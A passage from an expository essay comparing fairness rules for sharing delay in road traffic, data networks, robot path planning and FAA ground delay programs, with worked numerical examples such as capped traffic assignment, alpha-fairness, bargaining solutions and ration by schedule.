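| Friedrichshain | 13.3% | 67% | 1.65 | 2.06 |
| Winnipeg | 1.9% | 94% | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| Neukölln | 8.6% | 68% | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| Mitte, Prenzlauer Berg and Friedrichshain | 6.4% | 70% | 1.29 | 1.47 |
| Chicago | 2.2% | 84% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Berlin | 4.2% | 61% | 1.21 | 1.44 |

The cap kept between 61% and 94% of the saving, though the shares for Winnipeg and Chicago are approximate because the program stopped once it was within 0.5% of the best total. In Neukölln, 4.5% of drivers under the cap took over 10% longer than the fastest driver making the same trip, compared with 15.3% at the optimum. About 80% had a shorter trip than at equilibrium, and 0.3% had a trip at least 10% longer.

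These are good results for most drivers, but the moral argument is about the few who fare worst. With a 2% cap on normal length in Friedrichshain, one driver in a hundred still took over 65% longer than the fastest. That figure covers only 99% of drivers, so it doesn't show how badly the remaining 1% fared.

### Blending the equilibrium and the optimum

In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, Jalota and colleagues object mainly to this gap between normal length and experienced time. They instead cap the ratio of actual travel times and look for good allocations along a path from the equilibrium to the optimum.

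An optimum minimises total time, while an equilibrium minimises Rosenthal's tally, which adds up each road's latency as users join one by one. The algorithm of Jalota and colleagues minimises α times the total time plus (1 − α) times the tally, where α is a number from 0 to 1.

1. Choose a cap β on the unfairness ratio, and list the values of α to try, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
2. For each α, replace each road's latency ℓ(x) with ℓ(x) + α·x·ℓ′(x), and compute the equilibrium for these adjusted costs. It minimises the blend. Each driver in effect counts their own time plus a fraction α of the time they add to other people's trips.
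3. Using the real latencies, work out the total time and the unfairness ratio of each result.
4. Discard the results whose ratio exceeds β, and keep the one with the smallest total.

On the two roads, the adjusted travel time of the short road is 0.6x(1 + α), and traffic settles where this equals 108. Everyone stays on the short road until α reaches 0.8. About 95 drivers use it when α is 0.9, and 90 use it when α is 1. Jalota and colleagues prove that for two roads of this kind, the method finds the best allocation under any cap. On larger networks it may miss the best allocation, but it never does worse than the equilibrium.

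They also prove that when latency functions are polynomials of degree m, any α up to (β − 1)/m keeps the ratio within β. The argument resembles the one for the steepness bound. The adjusted cost of a route is between 1 and 1 + αm times its travel time, and all routes in use have the same adjusted cost, so their travel times differ by a factor of at most 1 + αm. For the fourth-power curves used in road planning, this guarantees a cap of 1.2 only for α up to 0.05. Larger values often satisfy the cap too, so the algorithm tries them all.

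Jalota and colleagues ran the method on six networks: Sioux Falls, Anaheim, Massachusetts and the Berlin districts of Tiergarten, Friedrichshain and Prenzlauer Berg. It could halve unfairness (evidently the amount by which the ratio exceeds its minimum of 1) while adding at most 2% to total travel time. Each run took 0.03 to 0.33 seconds, compared with 18 to 74 seconds for their version of the older algorithm. They describe this as a gain of at least three orders of magnitude, but their listed times differ by factors of roughly 90 to 670. They acknowledge that a better implementation of the older method would narrow the gap.

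For most caps, their method also gave lower totals. The older algorithm gave lower totals only in Sioux Falls and Prenzlauer Berg, and only at high levels of unfairness. Under tight caps, its totals were sometimes far above the equilibrium total. When normal lengths are equilibrium times, its totals can't exceed the equilibrium total except by small numerical errors, so the comparison probably didn't use the version that Jahn and colleagues recommend.

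The ratio that Jalota and colleagues calculate is also stricter than a comparison of drivers' actual travel times. It covers every route whose roads all carry some traffic between the same two points, even if nobody drives the whole route. If drivers swap roads between two stages so that everyone needs 90 minutes, the ratio still compares an imaginary driver who takes both short roads, in 60 minutes, with another who takes both long ones, in 120. The ratio is therefore 2, even though every actual driver has the same travel time. Capping it also limits the inequality between actual drivers, but can rule out allocations that treat everyone alike.

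### One outlier and the average

A cap on the ratio between the slowest and the fastest trip could force the allocator to give up a large saving because of one driver with an unusually slow route, even in a city of a million drivers. Su and colleagues call such measures brittle for this reason and propose capping average unfairness instead, which is the mean travel time divided by the shortest travel time among agents with the same origin and destination. If a driver's route is drawn by lot, this is the expected ratio of their travel time to the shortest.

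Average unfairness is provably lower than the unfairness ratio, unless everyone takes equally long and both are 1. Any allocation that satisfies a cap on the ratio therefore satisfies the same cap on the average, so the least total time under the average cap is never higher than under the ratio cap. On parallel roads it is strictly lower, unless the ratio cap already permits the full optimum. The best allocation under the ratio cap leaves some slack in the average, which the allocator can use to move a little traffic toward the optimum.

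This step can fail on other networks. In one of their examples, shaped like Braess's network, traffic divides between two routes that take 1.375 units of time each, while an unused third route would take 0.75. As soon as anyone drives the third route, the shortest time in use drops to about 0.75, which puts the average above any tight cap. The allocator therefore keeps that route empty, and the average trip takes longer than necessary. Both measures still give the allocation a perfect score of 1 because they cover only routes in use.

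Su and colleagues then tested the Anaheim, Sioux Falls, Massachusetts and Friedrichshain networks. They generated traffic patterns with the interpolation method, in steps of 0.01, and calculated both measures for each. At the same cap, the average measure allowed a strictly lower total at every data point except one in Friedrichshain. This result is weaker evidence for the new measure than it appears, because a cap of 1.1 on the average is looser than the same cap on the ratio, so lower totals are expected. At the optimum for the two roads, for example, the mean is 59.4 minutes and the shortest time is 54, so average unfairness is 1.1 while the ratio is 2.

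Varying the long road's travel time is the easiest way to judge whether using the average still protects the few. Every optimum in the table below has an unfairness ratio of 2.

| Minutes on the long road | Drivers sent that way | Minutes each of them loses compared with equilibrium | Total minutes saved | Average unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| 84 | 30 | 24 | 540 | 1.3 |
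| 108 | 10 | 48 | 60 | 1.1 |
| 118.8 | 1 | 58.8 | 0.6 | 1.01 |

Average unfairness decreases as the burden gets heavier and falls on fewer people. With a cap of 1.1 on the average, an allocator could send one driver on a trip of nearly two hours to save the group 36 seconds, but couldn't send fifty drivers down a road that wouldn't lengthen their trips and would save the others half an hour each, because the cap would allow only 27. Average unfairness is a reasonable measure of how much the typical driver has to envy. It doesn't address Rawls's and Scanlon's concern with what a person at the bottom has to bear, so an allocator who adopted it would need a separate limit on individual losses.

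### Fairness tests in a search for paths

Robots in a warehouse and drones in shared airspace face a stricter kind of congestion, because two of them can't occupy the same place at the same time. *Multi-agent path finding* is the problem of planning routes that avoid such collisions. In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026) add fairness tests to a standard method, Conflict-Based Search. They judge plans by each agent's *welfare*, the value it gets from arriving minus a penalty for every time step on the way, including steps spent waiting.

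Fair Conflict-Based Search first finds the shortest path for each agent, ignoring the others. If two agents would be in the same place at the same time, the program creates two new plans, each of which bars one of the agents from that place at that time and gives that agent a new path. It then takes the best-scoring plan on its list and looks for the next conflict.

An ordinary search stops at the first plan without conflicts, but the fair version examines every plan on its list. It stores each conflict-free plan in which no two agents' welfare differs by more than a chosen tolerance, then compares the stored plans. It discards a plan if another would give the worst-off agent more, or would give the worst-off the same and the next worst-off more, and so on. A further filter compares the agents' percentage gains and losses. Of the plans that pass, the program returns the one with the highest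 total welfare.

Suppose two robots reach a crossing together. Without delay, one would have a welfare of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and waiting one step lowers either robot's welfare by 0.1. If the better-off robot waits, the two end up with 0.8 and 0.5. If the other waits, they end up with 0.9 and 0.4. Total welfare is 1.3 either way, so an ordinary search ranks the two plans equally. With a tolerance of 0.4, the fair search keeps only the plan in which the better-off robot waits.

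A tighter tolerance can do harm. At 0.25, neither plan passes. A second algorithm from Anand and colleagues, which tries longer and longer paths for each agent, could satisfy the test by making the better-off robot wait another step, leaving the two with 0.7 and 0.5. The extra wait would benefit neither robot. Because the tolerance test comes before the comparison of worst-off agents, it can also remove the plan that would have been best for the worst-off agent.

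In their experiments, Anand and colleagues drew the value of each agent's arrival at random from 0.001 to 1, so two agents could differ widely in welfare even if neither was delayed. They ran both algorithms 100 times per setting on four grid maps, and both succeeded less often as the number of agents grew. On the smallest map, of 16 by 16 cells, Fair Conflict-Based Search took 0.6 to 34.6 seconds, while the second algorithm took less than 0.04 seconds.

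## The case for a weighted compromise

Many economists and engineers think that total delay and the heaviest individual burden both matter. They would give a minute of delay more weight when it falls on someone who is already badly off, but would not let that person's interests override everyone else's. An allocator who followed this approach could send many drivers down the long road when it takes 60 minutes and none when it takes 108. The approach is incomplete until someone specifies how much extra weight to give delay that falls on the badly off.

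### Three ways to share two links

Engineers who design data networks developed the best-known version of the compromise. Suppose two links in a row can each carry one unit of data per second. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries its own short flow. If the long flow sends at rate x, each short flow can send at 1 − x, and the total throughput is 2 − x.

An allocator who wants the most throughput sets x to 0, so the long flow sends nothing. Le Boudec (2021), in *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*, uses a similar example to warn against making throughput the main goal. Max-min fairness gives every flow a rate of 1/2. An allocator can find max-min rates by *water-filling*, which raises all rates together from zero until some link is full, freezes the flows that use that link, and keeps raising the others. Here both links fill at the same time. In Le Boudec's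 network, each link carries 10 megabits per second, and the long flow shares the first link with one short flow and the second with nine. The second link fills when every rate reaches 1 megabit per second, and the short flow on the first link then rises alone to 9.

*Proportional fairness* chooses the allocation where no change would produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. Equal shares of 1/2 fail this test, because cutting the long flow to 1/3 lowers its share by 33% and raises the share of each of the two short flows by 33%. The allocation that gives the long flow 1/3 passes. Returning to equal shares, for example, would raise the long flow's share by 50% and lower each short flow's by 25%, so the changes cancel out.

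A small change in a rate changes its logarithm by the change divided by the rate, which is the proportional change. The proportionally fair allocation therefore maximises the sum of the logarithms. For the two links this sum is log x + 2 log(1 − x), which is largest when 1/x = 2/(1 − x), so x = 1/3.

The long flow then uses a third of each link, or two thirds of a unit of capacity in total, the same as each short flow. Proportional fairness here equalises the capacity that flows use, whereas max-min fairness equalises their rates. Le Boudec calculates that with four links and four short flows, the long flow's proportionally fair share drops to 1/5, while its max-min share stays at 1/2. Which allocation is fair depends on whether a flow should get a lower rate because it needs more of the network. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, call this question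 controversial and offer a formula that covers both kinds of fairness.

### Alpha-fairness

If agent i gets a benefit uᵢ, *alpha-fairness* chooses the allocation that maximises

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1,

where α is zero or any positive number. (It is unrelated to the α with which Jalota and colleagues blend the equilibrium and the optimum.) When α is 0, W is the plain sum of benefits. When α is 1, it is the sum of logarithms, which gives proportional fairness. Mo and Walrand proved that as α grows without limit, the chosen allocation approaches the max-min one.

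Chen and Hooker's *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (2021) explains α as an exchange rate. To give one unit to agent i, the allocator will take up to (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units from a better-off agent j. If j has twice as much as i, the limit is one unit when α is 0, two when it is 1, four when it is 2 and 1,024 when it is 10. When α is very large, almost any loss to the better-off agent is acceptable, which is why the rule turns into max-min fairness.

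Chen and Hooker point out that when α is 1, the formula oddly rates ten units each no higher than one unit for one agent and 100 for the other. When α is 2, ten units each score the same as 5.03 for one agent and 1,000 for the other. The formula still protects the first agent in this second case, because no gain to the other could make up for cutting the first from ten units to below five.

For the two links, the long flow's rate is 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)). The last column of the table gives the total time the three flows need to send one unit of data each.

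| α | Long flow's rate | Each short flow's rate | Total throughput | Total sending time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | unlimited |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 5.83 |
| infinity | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 6 |

Total sending time is lowest when α is 2. *Bandwidth sharing* (Massoulié and Roberts, 2002) proposed this allocation as a criterion in its own right, based on the delays of transfers in progress. Virtamo's *Fairness* lists it as the member of the alpha family that minimises potential delay. An engineer who cared only about total delay would therefore choose the same allocation as one who judged allocations by data rates and had a fairly strong preference for equality.

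### How networks reach a fair allocation

No central allocator sets the rates of millions of internet connections. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) proved in *Rate control in communication networks* that senders can reach a proportionally fair allocation by following a simple rule. Each link sends a signal that rises with congestion. Each sender keeps raising its rate by a fixed amount, and lowers it in proportion to its rate times the sum of the signals along its route. The rates settle when these two adjustments balance, at which point the rate times the sum of the signals is the same for every sender. In the two-link example, this sum is twice as large for the long flow as for a short one, so the long flow gets half the rate, 1/3 against 2/3.

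Mo and Walrand removed the need for price signals. In their scheme, each sender measures its packets' round-trip time, works out how many are waiting in queues, and adjusts how much it sends to hold that number at a target. The long flow waits in two queues, so it reaches the target at half the rate. Larger values of α require a higher target for slow flows. Mo and Walrand consider that version mainly of theoretical interest because the changing queues make it hard to build. They simulated the basic version with five connections of different lengths that shared a bottleneck. The fastest got 1.26 times the throughput of the slowest, compared with 3.1 times under TCP Reno, a standard internet protocol of the time.

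### Nash's axioms and an alternative

The mathematician John Nash had arrived at the same rule in 1950 by asking how two people should divide the gains from a bargain, given what each would have if they failed to agree. He set four conditions, or axioms:

1. No other feasible outcome would make one person better off without making the other worse off.
2. If the two people's positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
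3. Changing the scale on which one person's utility is measured doesn't change the outcome.
4. If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

Nash proved that maximising the product of the two gains is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so this rule is proportional fairness, with benefits measured from the point of no agreement.

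In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule that gives up the fourth axiom. Suppose an airport can alternate among three plans: one saves airline A 100 minutes of delay and B none, one saves B 100 minutes and A none, and one saves each airline 75. Nash's rule picks the third. If the airport then finds a fourth plan that saves A 100 minutes and B 70, Nash's rule switches to it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. B now saves five minutes less, although the airport has only gained an option.

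The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get if the other's interests didn't matter, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Each airline could save at most 100 minutes, so the rule alternates between plans to save each of them 76.9, and neither loses from the discovery. New options never hurt anyone under this rule as long as they leave each party's maximum unchanged, a guarantee that Nash's rule lacks. The drawback of this guarantee is that options nobody uses can affect the result. If a regulation capped B's saving at 80 minutes, 76.9 each would still be possible, but the rule would save A 90.9 and B 72.7.

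*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the rule as a normalised form of maximin. On the two links, each flow could send at a rate of 1 alone, so equal fractions give each flow 1/2, as max-min fairness does. Where people's maximums differ, the rule favours those with more to gain. Chen and Hooker object that it might give treatment to patients with colds so that they reach the same fraction of their potential health as patients with kidney failure.

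They also doubt that Nash's axioms show his rule is fair. The third axiom makes the result independent of how one person's utility compares with another's, and judging fairness arguably requires that comparison. Nash's rule also takes the point of no agreement as given, so an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome.

### Turning delay into a benefit

All these formulas divide something that people want more of. People want less delay, so an allocator has to turn it into a benefit by subtracting it from some baseline. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, do this in two ways. In a call centre, a caller's benefit is the value of the service minus what the caller loses by waiting. An airline's benefit is the minutes of delay it avoids compared with *ration by schedule*, the American rule that gives a reduced number of landing slots to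 flights in the order of their original schedule.

On the two roads, we can measure each driver's benefit against the value of arriving. If the trip is worth 240 minutes of a driver's time, a driver on the 108-minute road still gains 132. The 60 minutes that everyone needs at equilibrium might be a more natural baseline, but it would give that driver a benefit of minus 48, which has no logarithm, so proportional fairness couldn't permit any diversion. The table shows how many drivers a proportionally fair allocator would send the long way with the value of arriving as the baseline.

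| Value of arriving, in minutes | Drivers sent the long way |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0 |
| 180 | 0 |
| 240 | 3 |
| 480 | 7 |
| 1,440 | 9 |

Every row uses the same roads and fairness rule. A higher baseline makes everybody look well off, so the difference between 54 and 108 minutes is smaller in percentage terms, and the result approaches the system optimum of ten drivers.

The results are stranger if we measure benefit by speed instead of time, as network engineers do with data rates. If each driver's benefit is one divided by their travel time, proportional fairness sends 34 drivers the long way and the total rises to 6,286 minutes, worse than leaving everyone on the short road. Maximising the sum of speeds would send 99 drivers the long way so that one could have an empty road.

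The baseline can also determine who receives a saving. Suppose airline A faces 200 minutes of delay under ration by schedule and airline B faces 100, and better planning can remove 100 minutes, divided in any way. If the allocator measures benefit as the reduction from these delays, proportional fairness saves each airline 50 minutes, which leaves A with 150 and B with 50. If the allocator instead defines benefit as 300 minutes minus the delay, both airlines end up with 100 minutes, and A receives the whole saving. A regulator who commits to proportional fairness must therefore still choose the baseline, which is the most contentious part of the decision.

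### Squaring the times

An allocator can avoid choosing a baseline for benefits by penalising long trips directly. The simplest way is to minimise the sum of squared travel times, so that a trip that takes twice as long counts four times as much. Squaring is the p = 2 case of a more general rule that raises each time to a power p before adding. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that this rule ranges from minimising the plain sum, when p is 1, to minimising the largest value, when p is infinite. Minimising the sum of squared times is also the same as applying alpha-fairness to speeds with α set to 3.

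When the long road takes 108 minutes, the squared travel times add up to 360,000 at equilibrium and 379,080 at the system optimum. Sending even one driver to the long road raises the sum to about 360,972, so the allocator sends nobody. Under the squared rule, it still diverts drivers when doing so saves more time and delays each diverted driver less.

| Minutes on the long road | Drivers sent to minimise total time | Minutes saved | Drivers sent to minimise squared times | Minutes saved |
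|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 1,500 | 42 | 1,462 |
| 84 | 30 | 540 | 19 | 467 |
| 96 | 20 | 240 | 8 | 154 |
| 108 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rule comes close to what someone who weighed both concerns would want. It keeps 97% of the saving in the first row and gives up all of it in the last, although all four optima have the same unfairness ratio.

Squaring also has a baseline problem, because the allocator must decide whether to square the whole trip time or only the delay. Suppose one driver has a 10-minute trip and another has a 60-minute trip, and one of them must wait ten minutes. If the allocator squares only the delays, the total is the same whichever driver waits. If it squares whole trip times, it makes the driver with the shorter trip wait, since 20² + 60² is less than 10² + 70².

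### Ranks, penalties and thresholds

A *generalised Gini* rule sorts trips from longest to shortest and gives each a weight that falls with its rank. (The name comes from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality.) Suppose the weights for 100 drivers fall evenly from 1.99 for the longest trip to 0.01 for the shortest. With the long road at 108 minutes, the weighted total is 6,000 at equilibrium and 6,426 at the optimum, and under this rule nobody takes the long road. These weights protect the drivers with the longest trips, but they ignore how much longer those trips are. The slowest driver's minutes are multiplied by 1.99 whether that driver arrives a minute or an hour after everyone else.

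Another common method adds a penalty for inequality to the total. One such penalty is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of drivers, divided by the number of drivers. At the optimum, 900 pairs differ by 54 minutes, so the penalty is 486 and the score is again 6,426. The scores match exactly because this penalty is another way to write those rank weights. Chen and Hooker show that multiplying total benefit by one minus the Gini coefficient produces a penalty of this kind, and ask why that weight should suit every application.

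The allocator could instead penalise the longest trip by adding μ times its length to the total. The optimum then scores 5,940 + 108μ and the equilibrium 6,000 + 60μ, so the equilibrium has the lower score once μ exceeds 1.25. At that point the number of drivers assigned the 108-minute trip jumps from ten to none, because the penalty is the same whether one driver makes that trip or ten do.

*Threshold* rules switch between the two aims. Alan Williams and Richard Cookson suggested two of them in 2000 for a choice between two people, and later work extended both to larger groups. The *utility-threshold* rule protects the worst-off until doing so increases the total too much. For travel times, it counts each trip as Δ minutes longer than it is, but never as longer than the longest trip, and minimises the sum. The *equity-threshold* rule minimises the total until inequality becomes too great.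 Under this rule, once a trip is Δ minutes shorter than the longest, shortening it further does not improve the result.

Chen and Hooker prefer Δ to α because it has a practical meaning, since the utility-threshold rule counts anyone within Δ of the worst-off as disadvantaged. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (2024), a model for scheduling aircraft over cities, adopts a threshold function for the same reason. This meaning seems less clear in the two-road example. With the long road at 108 minutes, the ninety short trips at the optimum count as 54 + Δ minutes each, while every trip at equilibrium counts as 60. The total at the optimum is therefore 5,940 + 90Δ, against 6,000 at equilibrium, so a Δ of one minute keeps everyone on the short road. A planner who chose one minute to express very slight concern for the worst-off would be surprised by this result. When the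 long road takes 84 minutes, the rule still sends drivers along it until Δ reaches about eight minutes.

The equity threshold is easier to predict because it acts much like a cap on the gap between the longest and shortest trips. It sends no drivers onto the 108-minute road when Δ is 48 minutes, three when Δ is 50, and all ten when Δ is 54.

Both threshold rules focus on the worst-off agent, so they can treat very different outcomes for other disadvantaged agents as equally good. Chen and Hooker reduce this insensitivity by solving a series of problems that protect the worst-off agent first, then the next worst-off, and so on. One clear advantage of rank weights, gap penalties and thresholds over alpha-fairness is that adding the same baseline to everyone's benefit leaves the decision unchanged, because these methods depend on differences between agents.

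### Choosing the weight

Critics of these methods say that the weight is arbitrary. Chen and Hooker find no meaning for α apart from its role in the formula, and *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* observes that users often can't tell in advance which value suits their application. The same criticism applies to the simpler rules, because they also fix a weight that has to be justified. Minimising the total sets α to 0, and max-min fairness sets it to infinity.

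One way to choose α is to ask planners how much they would take from a better-off agent to give one unit to a worse-off agent. A planner who would take up to four units from an agent with twice as much has an α of 2. The answers will mean little unless planners know which baseline defines "twice as much".

Evidence about how people treat risk could also help set α. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, the economist Anthony Atkinson built the formula in 1970 on existing measures of how strongly people avoid risk. A utilitarian can accept it without any separate concern for fairness, because it describes people for whom each extra unit of benefit is worth less than the one before. Harsanyi's proposal to infer weights from the gambles people accept would then give a value for α. But an allocator who has already converted minutes into utility this way, and then applies α again for fairness,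 gives the worst-off a second advantage that needs a separate justification.

Bertsimas and colleagues propose that the manager choose α by deciding how much loss is acceptable. They calculate the largest loss that each α could cause in the total benefit and in the worst-off agent's benefit. For four parties who could each gain equally, a manager who will give up at most 20% of the total should set α to about 1. One who will let the worst-off agent fall at most 20% below its max-min level should set it to about 3, and one who wants the two worst-case losses to be equal should set it to 2. A manager could calculate the losses from past cases instead, but Bertsimas and colleagues expect that airlines would argue over which days to include. Their method sets the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour, but it guards against losses that may rarely occur.

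The exact value of α sometimes makes little difference. Verloop, Borst and Núñez Queija (2006) compared alpha-fair sharing with the policies that minimise average delay in some simple line networks. Those policies were only modestly better than alpha-fair sharing with a fixed α, provided α was not too small.

An allocator can also check how far the weight would have to move to change the decision. Suppose the allocator raises travel times to a power before adding them. If the long road takes 108 minutes, any power above about 1.6 keeps everyone on the short road, so people who disagree mildly about fairness will disagree about whether to send anyone on the long one. If the long road takes 84 minutes, the allocator sends at least one driver for any power up to about 5.5, and if it takes 60 minutes, the allocator does so for any power. In the last two cases, people with very different views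 of fairness could agree to send somebody and argue only about how many.

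## The case for keeping the original order

Methods based on squares, ranks or thresholds divide delay according to its size. Some people would first ask who was due to use the resource, and when. They argue that agents who have planned around a place in line have a claim to it. For example, an airline that sells a nine o'clock arrival has scheduled a crew for it, and its passengers have arranged onward trains and meetings. If fog reduces the number of landings, people who hold this view accept that every flight may have to wait longer, but they think it unfair for a flight to lose its place to one that was due later.

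The two roads have no line, but the allocator could create one by letting drivers reserve the short road in advance. If the plan is to put 90 cars there, the last ten drivers to reserve take the long road. The order of reservations determines which drivers take the long road, but the allocator still has to decide how many should. This limitation doesn't matter at a single runway, where the total delay is the same in any order, and the view has had the most influence at airports.

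### How a ground delay program works

Airline schedules assume good weather, as Ball and Vossen (2003) illustrate with arrivals at San Francisco in *Resource Rationing and Exchange Methods in Air Traffic Management*. When the weather is bad, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, may start a *ground delay program*. It holds aircraft at their departure airports until the destination can take them, so that fewer have to circle in the air. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* and an older FAA order describe most of the procedure:

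1. The FAA consults the affected control centres and the airlines, forecasts how many aircraft can land in each hour, and divides the time into arrival slots.
2. It distributes the slots through ration by schedule. The flight with the earliest scheduled arrival gets the first slot it can use, then the flight due next, and so on.
3. It subtracts each flight's expected flying time from its slot to find when the aircraft should take off.
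4. Airlines rearrange their own flights. An airline might cancel one flight, for example, and move a more important one into its slot.
5. The FAA runs *compression*, which moves flights up into slots that cancellations have left empty.

Suppose a runway usually handles one landing every five minutes, and fog cuts this to one every ten. Airlines A and B each have three flights due to land.

| Flight | Due | Slot under ration by schedule | Delay in minutes | Slot after A cancels A2 | Delay in minutes |
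|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9:00 | 9:00 | 0 | 9:00 | 0 |
| B1 | 9:05 | 9:10 | 5 | 9:10 | 5 |
| A2 | 9:10 | 9:20 | 10 | – | – |
| B2 | 9:15 | 9:30 | 15 | 9:20 | 5 |
| A3 | 9:25 | 9:40 | 15 | 9:30 | 5 |
| B3 | 9:30 | 9:50 | 20 | 9:40 | 10 |

Ration by schedule gives A's flights 25 minutes of delay in all and B's flights 40. When A cancels A2, A3 can't use the freed 9:20 slot because it isn't due until 9:25. B2 can, so it moves up and A gets B2's 9:30 slot in exchange. A3 moves into that slot and frees the one at 9:40, which goes to B3. A ends up with B3's old 9:50 slot, which no flight needs. B2, A3 and B3 each save ten minutes.

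Keeping the order also satisfies people who care most about limiting the heaviest burden. *A General Approach to Equity in Traffic Flow Management* (Vossen, Ball and colleagues, 2003) reports that ration by schedule minimises total delay and is max-min fair when no flight is exempt. Max-min fair means that the only way to shorten one flight's delay is to give another flight a delay longer than the first one had.

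Suppose one flight is due at time a and another at a later time b, and the two available slots are s and a later one, t. In the original order, the delays are s − a and t − b. If the flights swap, the delays are t − a and s − b. The sum is the same, but t − a is longer than either original delay. In the table, B2 could land at 9:20 only if A2 moved back to 9:30, which would delay A2 by 20 minutes, more than the 15 that B2 had before.

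At one runway, then, an allocator could accept the same order whether the aim was to minimise total delay, the longest delay or the sum of squared delays. This result treats each flight as a separate agent, so a full jet counts no more than a nearly empty one. Vossen and colleagues find it remarkable that a procedure developed through war games and negotiation has properties that theorists had studied for other reasons, but they add that these properties may be why the parties could agree on it.

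### Why airlines used to withhold information

The FAA and the airlines developed these rules in the 1990s in a joint program called Collaborative Decision Making. Before that, the FAA had usually interpreted fairness as first come, first served, which sounds similar but has a different effect when plans change.

Suppose a mechanical fault prevents A2 from landing before 9:20. It already has the 9:20 slot, so the fault doesn't delay it. But if controllers rank flights by their latest expected arrival, reporting the fault moves A2 from 9:10 to 9:20 in the ranking, behind B2. A2 then lands at 9:30, ten minutes later than if the airline hadn't reported the fault. Ranking by the original schedule removes this penalty for honesty, because reporting a problem doesn't change a flight's place.

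Cancellations created a similar problem. If A2 is cancelled and controllers give its slot to B2, airline B can then move B3 into the 9:30 slot that B2 no longer needs. B saves 30 minutes and A saves none, so A has no reason to announce the cancellation early, and has some reason to delay the announcement if B is a competitor. Compression saves the same 30 minutes but gives ten of them to A.

According to Vossen and colleagues, airlines had been reluctant to share their information because they thought the old system was unfair and that sharing would help competitors. The FAA therefore planned its programs from outdated data. Under the new rules, airlines began to send current information, so controllers could fill slots that would otherwise have gone to flights that weren't coming. Respecting each airline's place thus made the whole system more efficient, which is some of the best practical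 evidence for the claims-based view.

### When a flight has to queue twice

The argument for keeping the original order works only when there is one bottleneck. Storms can also close part of the sky, and the FAA then runs an *airspace flow program*, which assigns times for entering that region just as a ground delay program assigns landing times. Some flights need both an entry time and a landing time.

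Suppose five flights are due at 10:00, 10:05, 10:10, 10:15 and 10:20, and fog again limits the runway to one landing every ten minutes, starting at 10:00. The first flight must also cross a stormy region, and the program there delays it by 30 minutes, so it can't land before 10:30. The airport has several options.

| Rule for the held flight | Total delay in minutes | Later-due flights that land before it | Delay beyond what each flight should expect |
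|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may land before it | 200 | 0 | 30 minutes for each of the other four |
| It joins the back of the queue at the airport | 100 | 4 | 20 minutes for the held flight |
| It takes the first slot it can reach | 100 | 2 | 10 minutes for each of the last two |

Keeping strict order wastes three slots and doubles the total delay without helping the flight whose place it protects. Sending that flight to the back of the queue is efficient but penalises it twice, first for the storm and then for arriving late because of the storm. The last option keeps the flight as close to its original place as possible, but delays two flights that the storm didn't affect.

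The same conflict arises in real programs. *FAA TMI Interaction*, a guide from the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), describes an option that lets flights in an airspace program keep their times when a ground delay program starts at their destination. The remaining flights share the slots that are left. In the guide's example, the protected flights wait 30 minutes on average and the others wait 90. The guide also warns that more aircraft may arrive than the airport can take.

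The last column of the table uses a measure from *Equitable and Efficient Coordination in Traffic Flow Management* (Barnhart, Bertsimas, Caramanis and Fearing, 2012). A flight's expected delay is the longest delay it would have at any congested place on its route if that place were the only one congested and served all flights in scheduled order. Any delay beyond that is the flight's *time-order deviation*. The held flight has an expected delay of 30 minutes because of the storm, so landing at 10:30 gives it a deviation of zero, even though two flights due after it land first.

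They then wrote an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, to minimise total deviation directly. In programs of this kind, each unknown is 1 if a given flight has reached a given place by a given time and 0 if it has not. The constraints limit the number of flights entering each place to its capacity and stop a flight from crossing a region faster than it can fly. A computer searches for the values that satisfy every constraint with the least total deviation.

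Barnhart and colleagues also tried a penalty that grows exponentially the later a flight runs. In the table, the second and third options have the same total delay and the same total deviation of 20 minutes. If the penalty doubles with every ten minutes of delay, the second option scores about 42 and the third about 25, mostly because one flight's 50-minute delay accounts for 32 points. The option that spreads the extra delay therefore gets the lower penalty. In tests on historical and hypothetical scenarios, the exponential penalty was far quicker to compute than the direct method and balanced delay and fairness about as well. Barnhart and colleagues estimated that it could save $25 million to $50 million a year across the American system. The saving is modest for an industry of that size, but it shows that coordination can improve while keeping the order airlines accept as fair.

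### Exemption bias

Even with a single runway, flights can land out of their scheduled order because the FAA exempts some of them from delay. Flights already in the air are exempt because they can't be held on the ground. The FAA also tends to exempt flights from distant airports, which would have to wait on the ground five or six hours before landing, when the forecast is still uncertain. If the fog then lifted early, they would have waited unnecessarily.

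Exempt flights get their slots first, and the rest share what is left. Suppose A2 and A3 in the six-flight example are long-distance flights. A2 now lands at 9:10 and A3 at 9:30, while B's flights land at 9:20, 9:40 and 9:50. The total delay is still 65 minutes, but A's share has fallen from 25 minutes to five and B's has risen from 40 to 60. An airline that mostly flies short routes can lose this way whenever the weather is bad.

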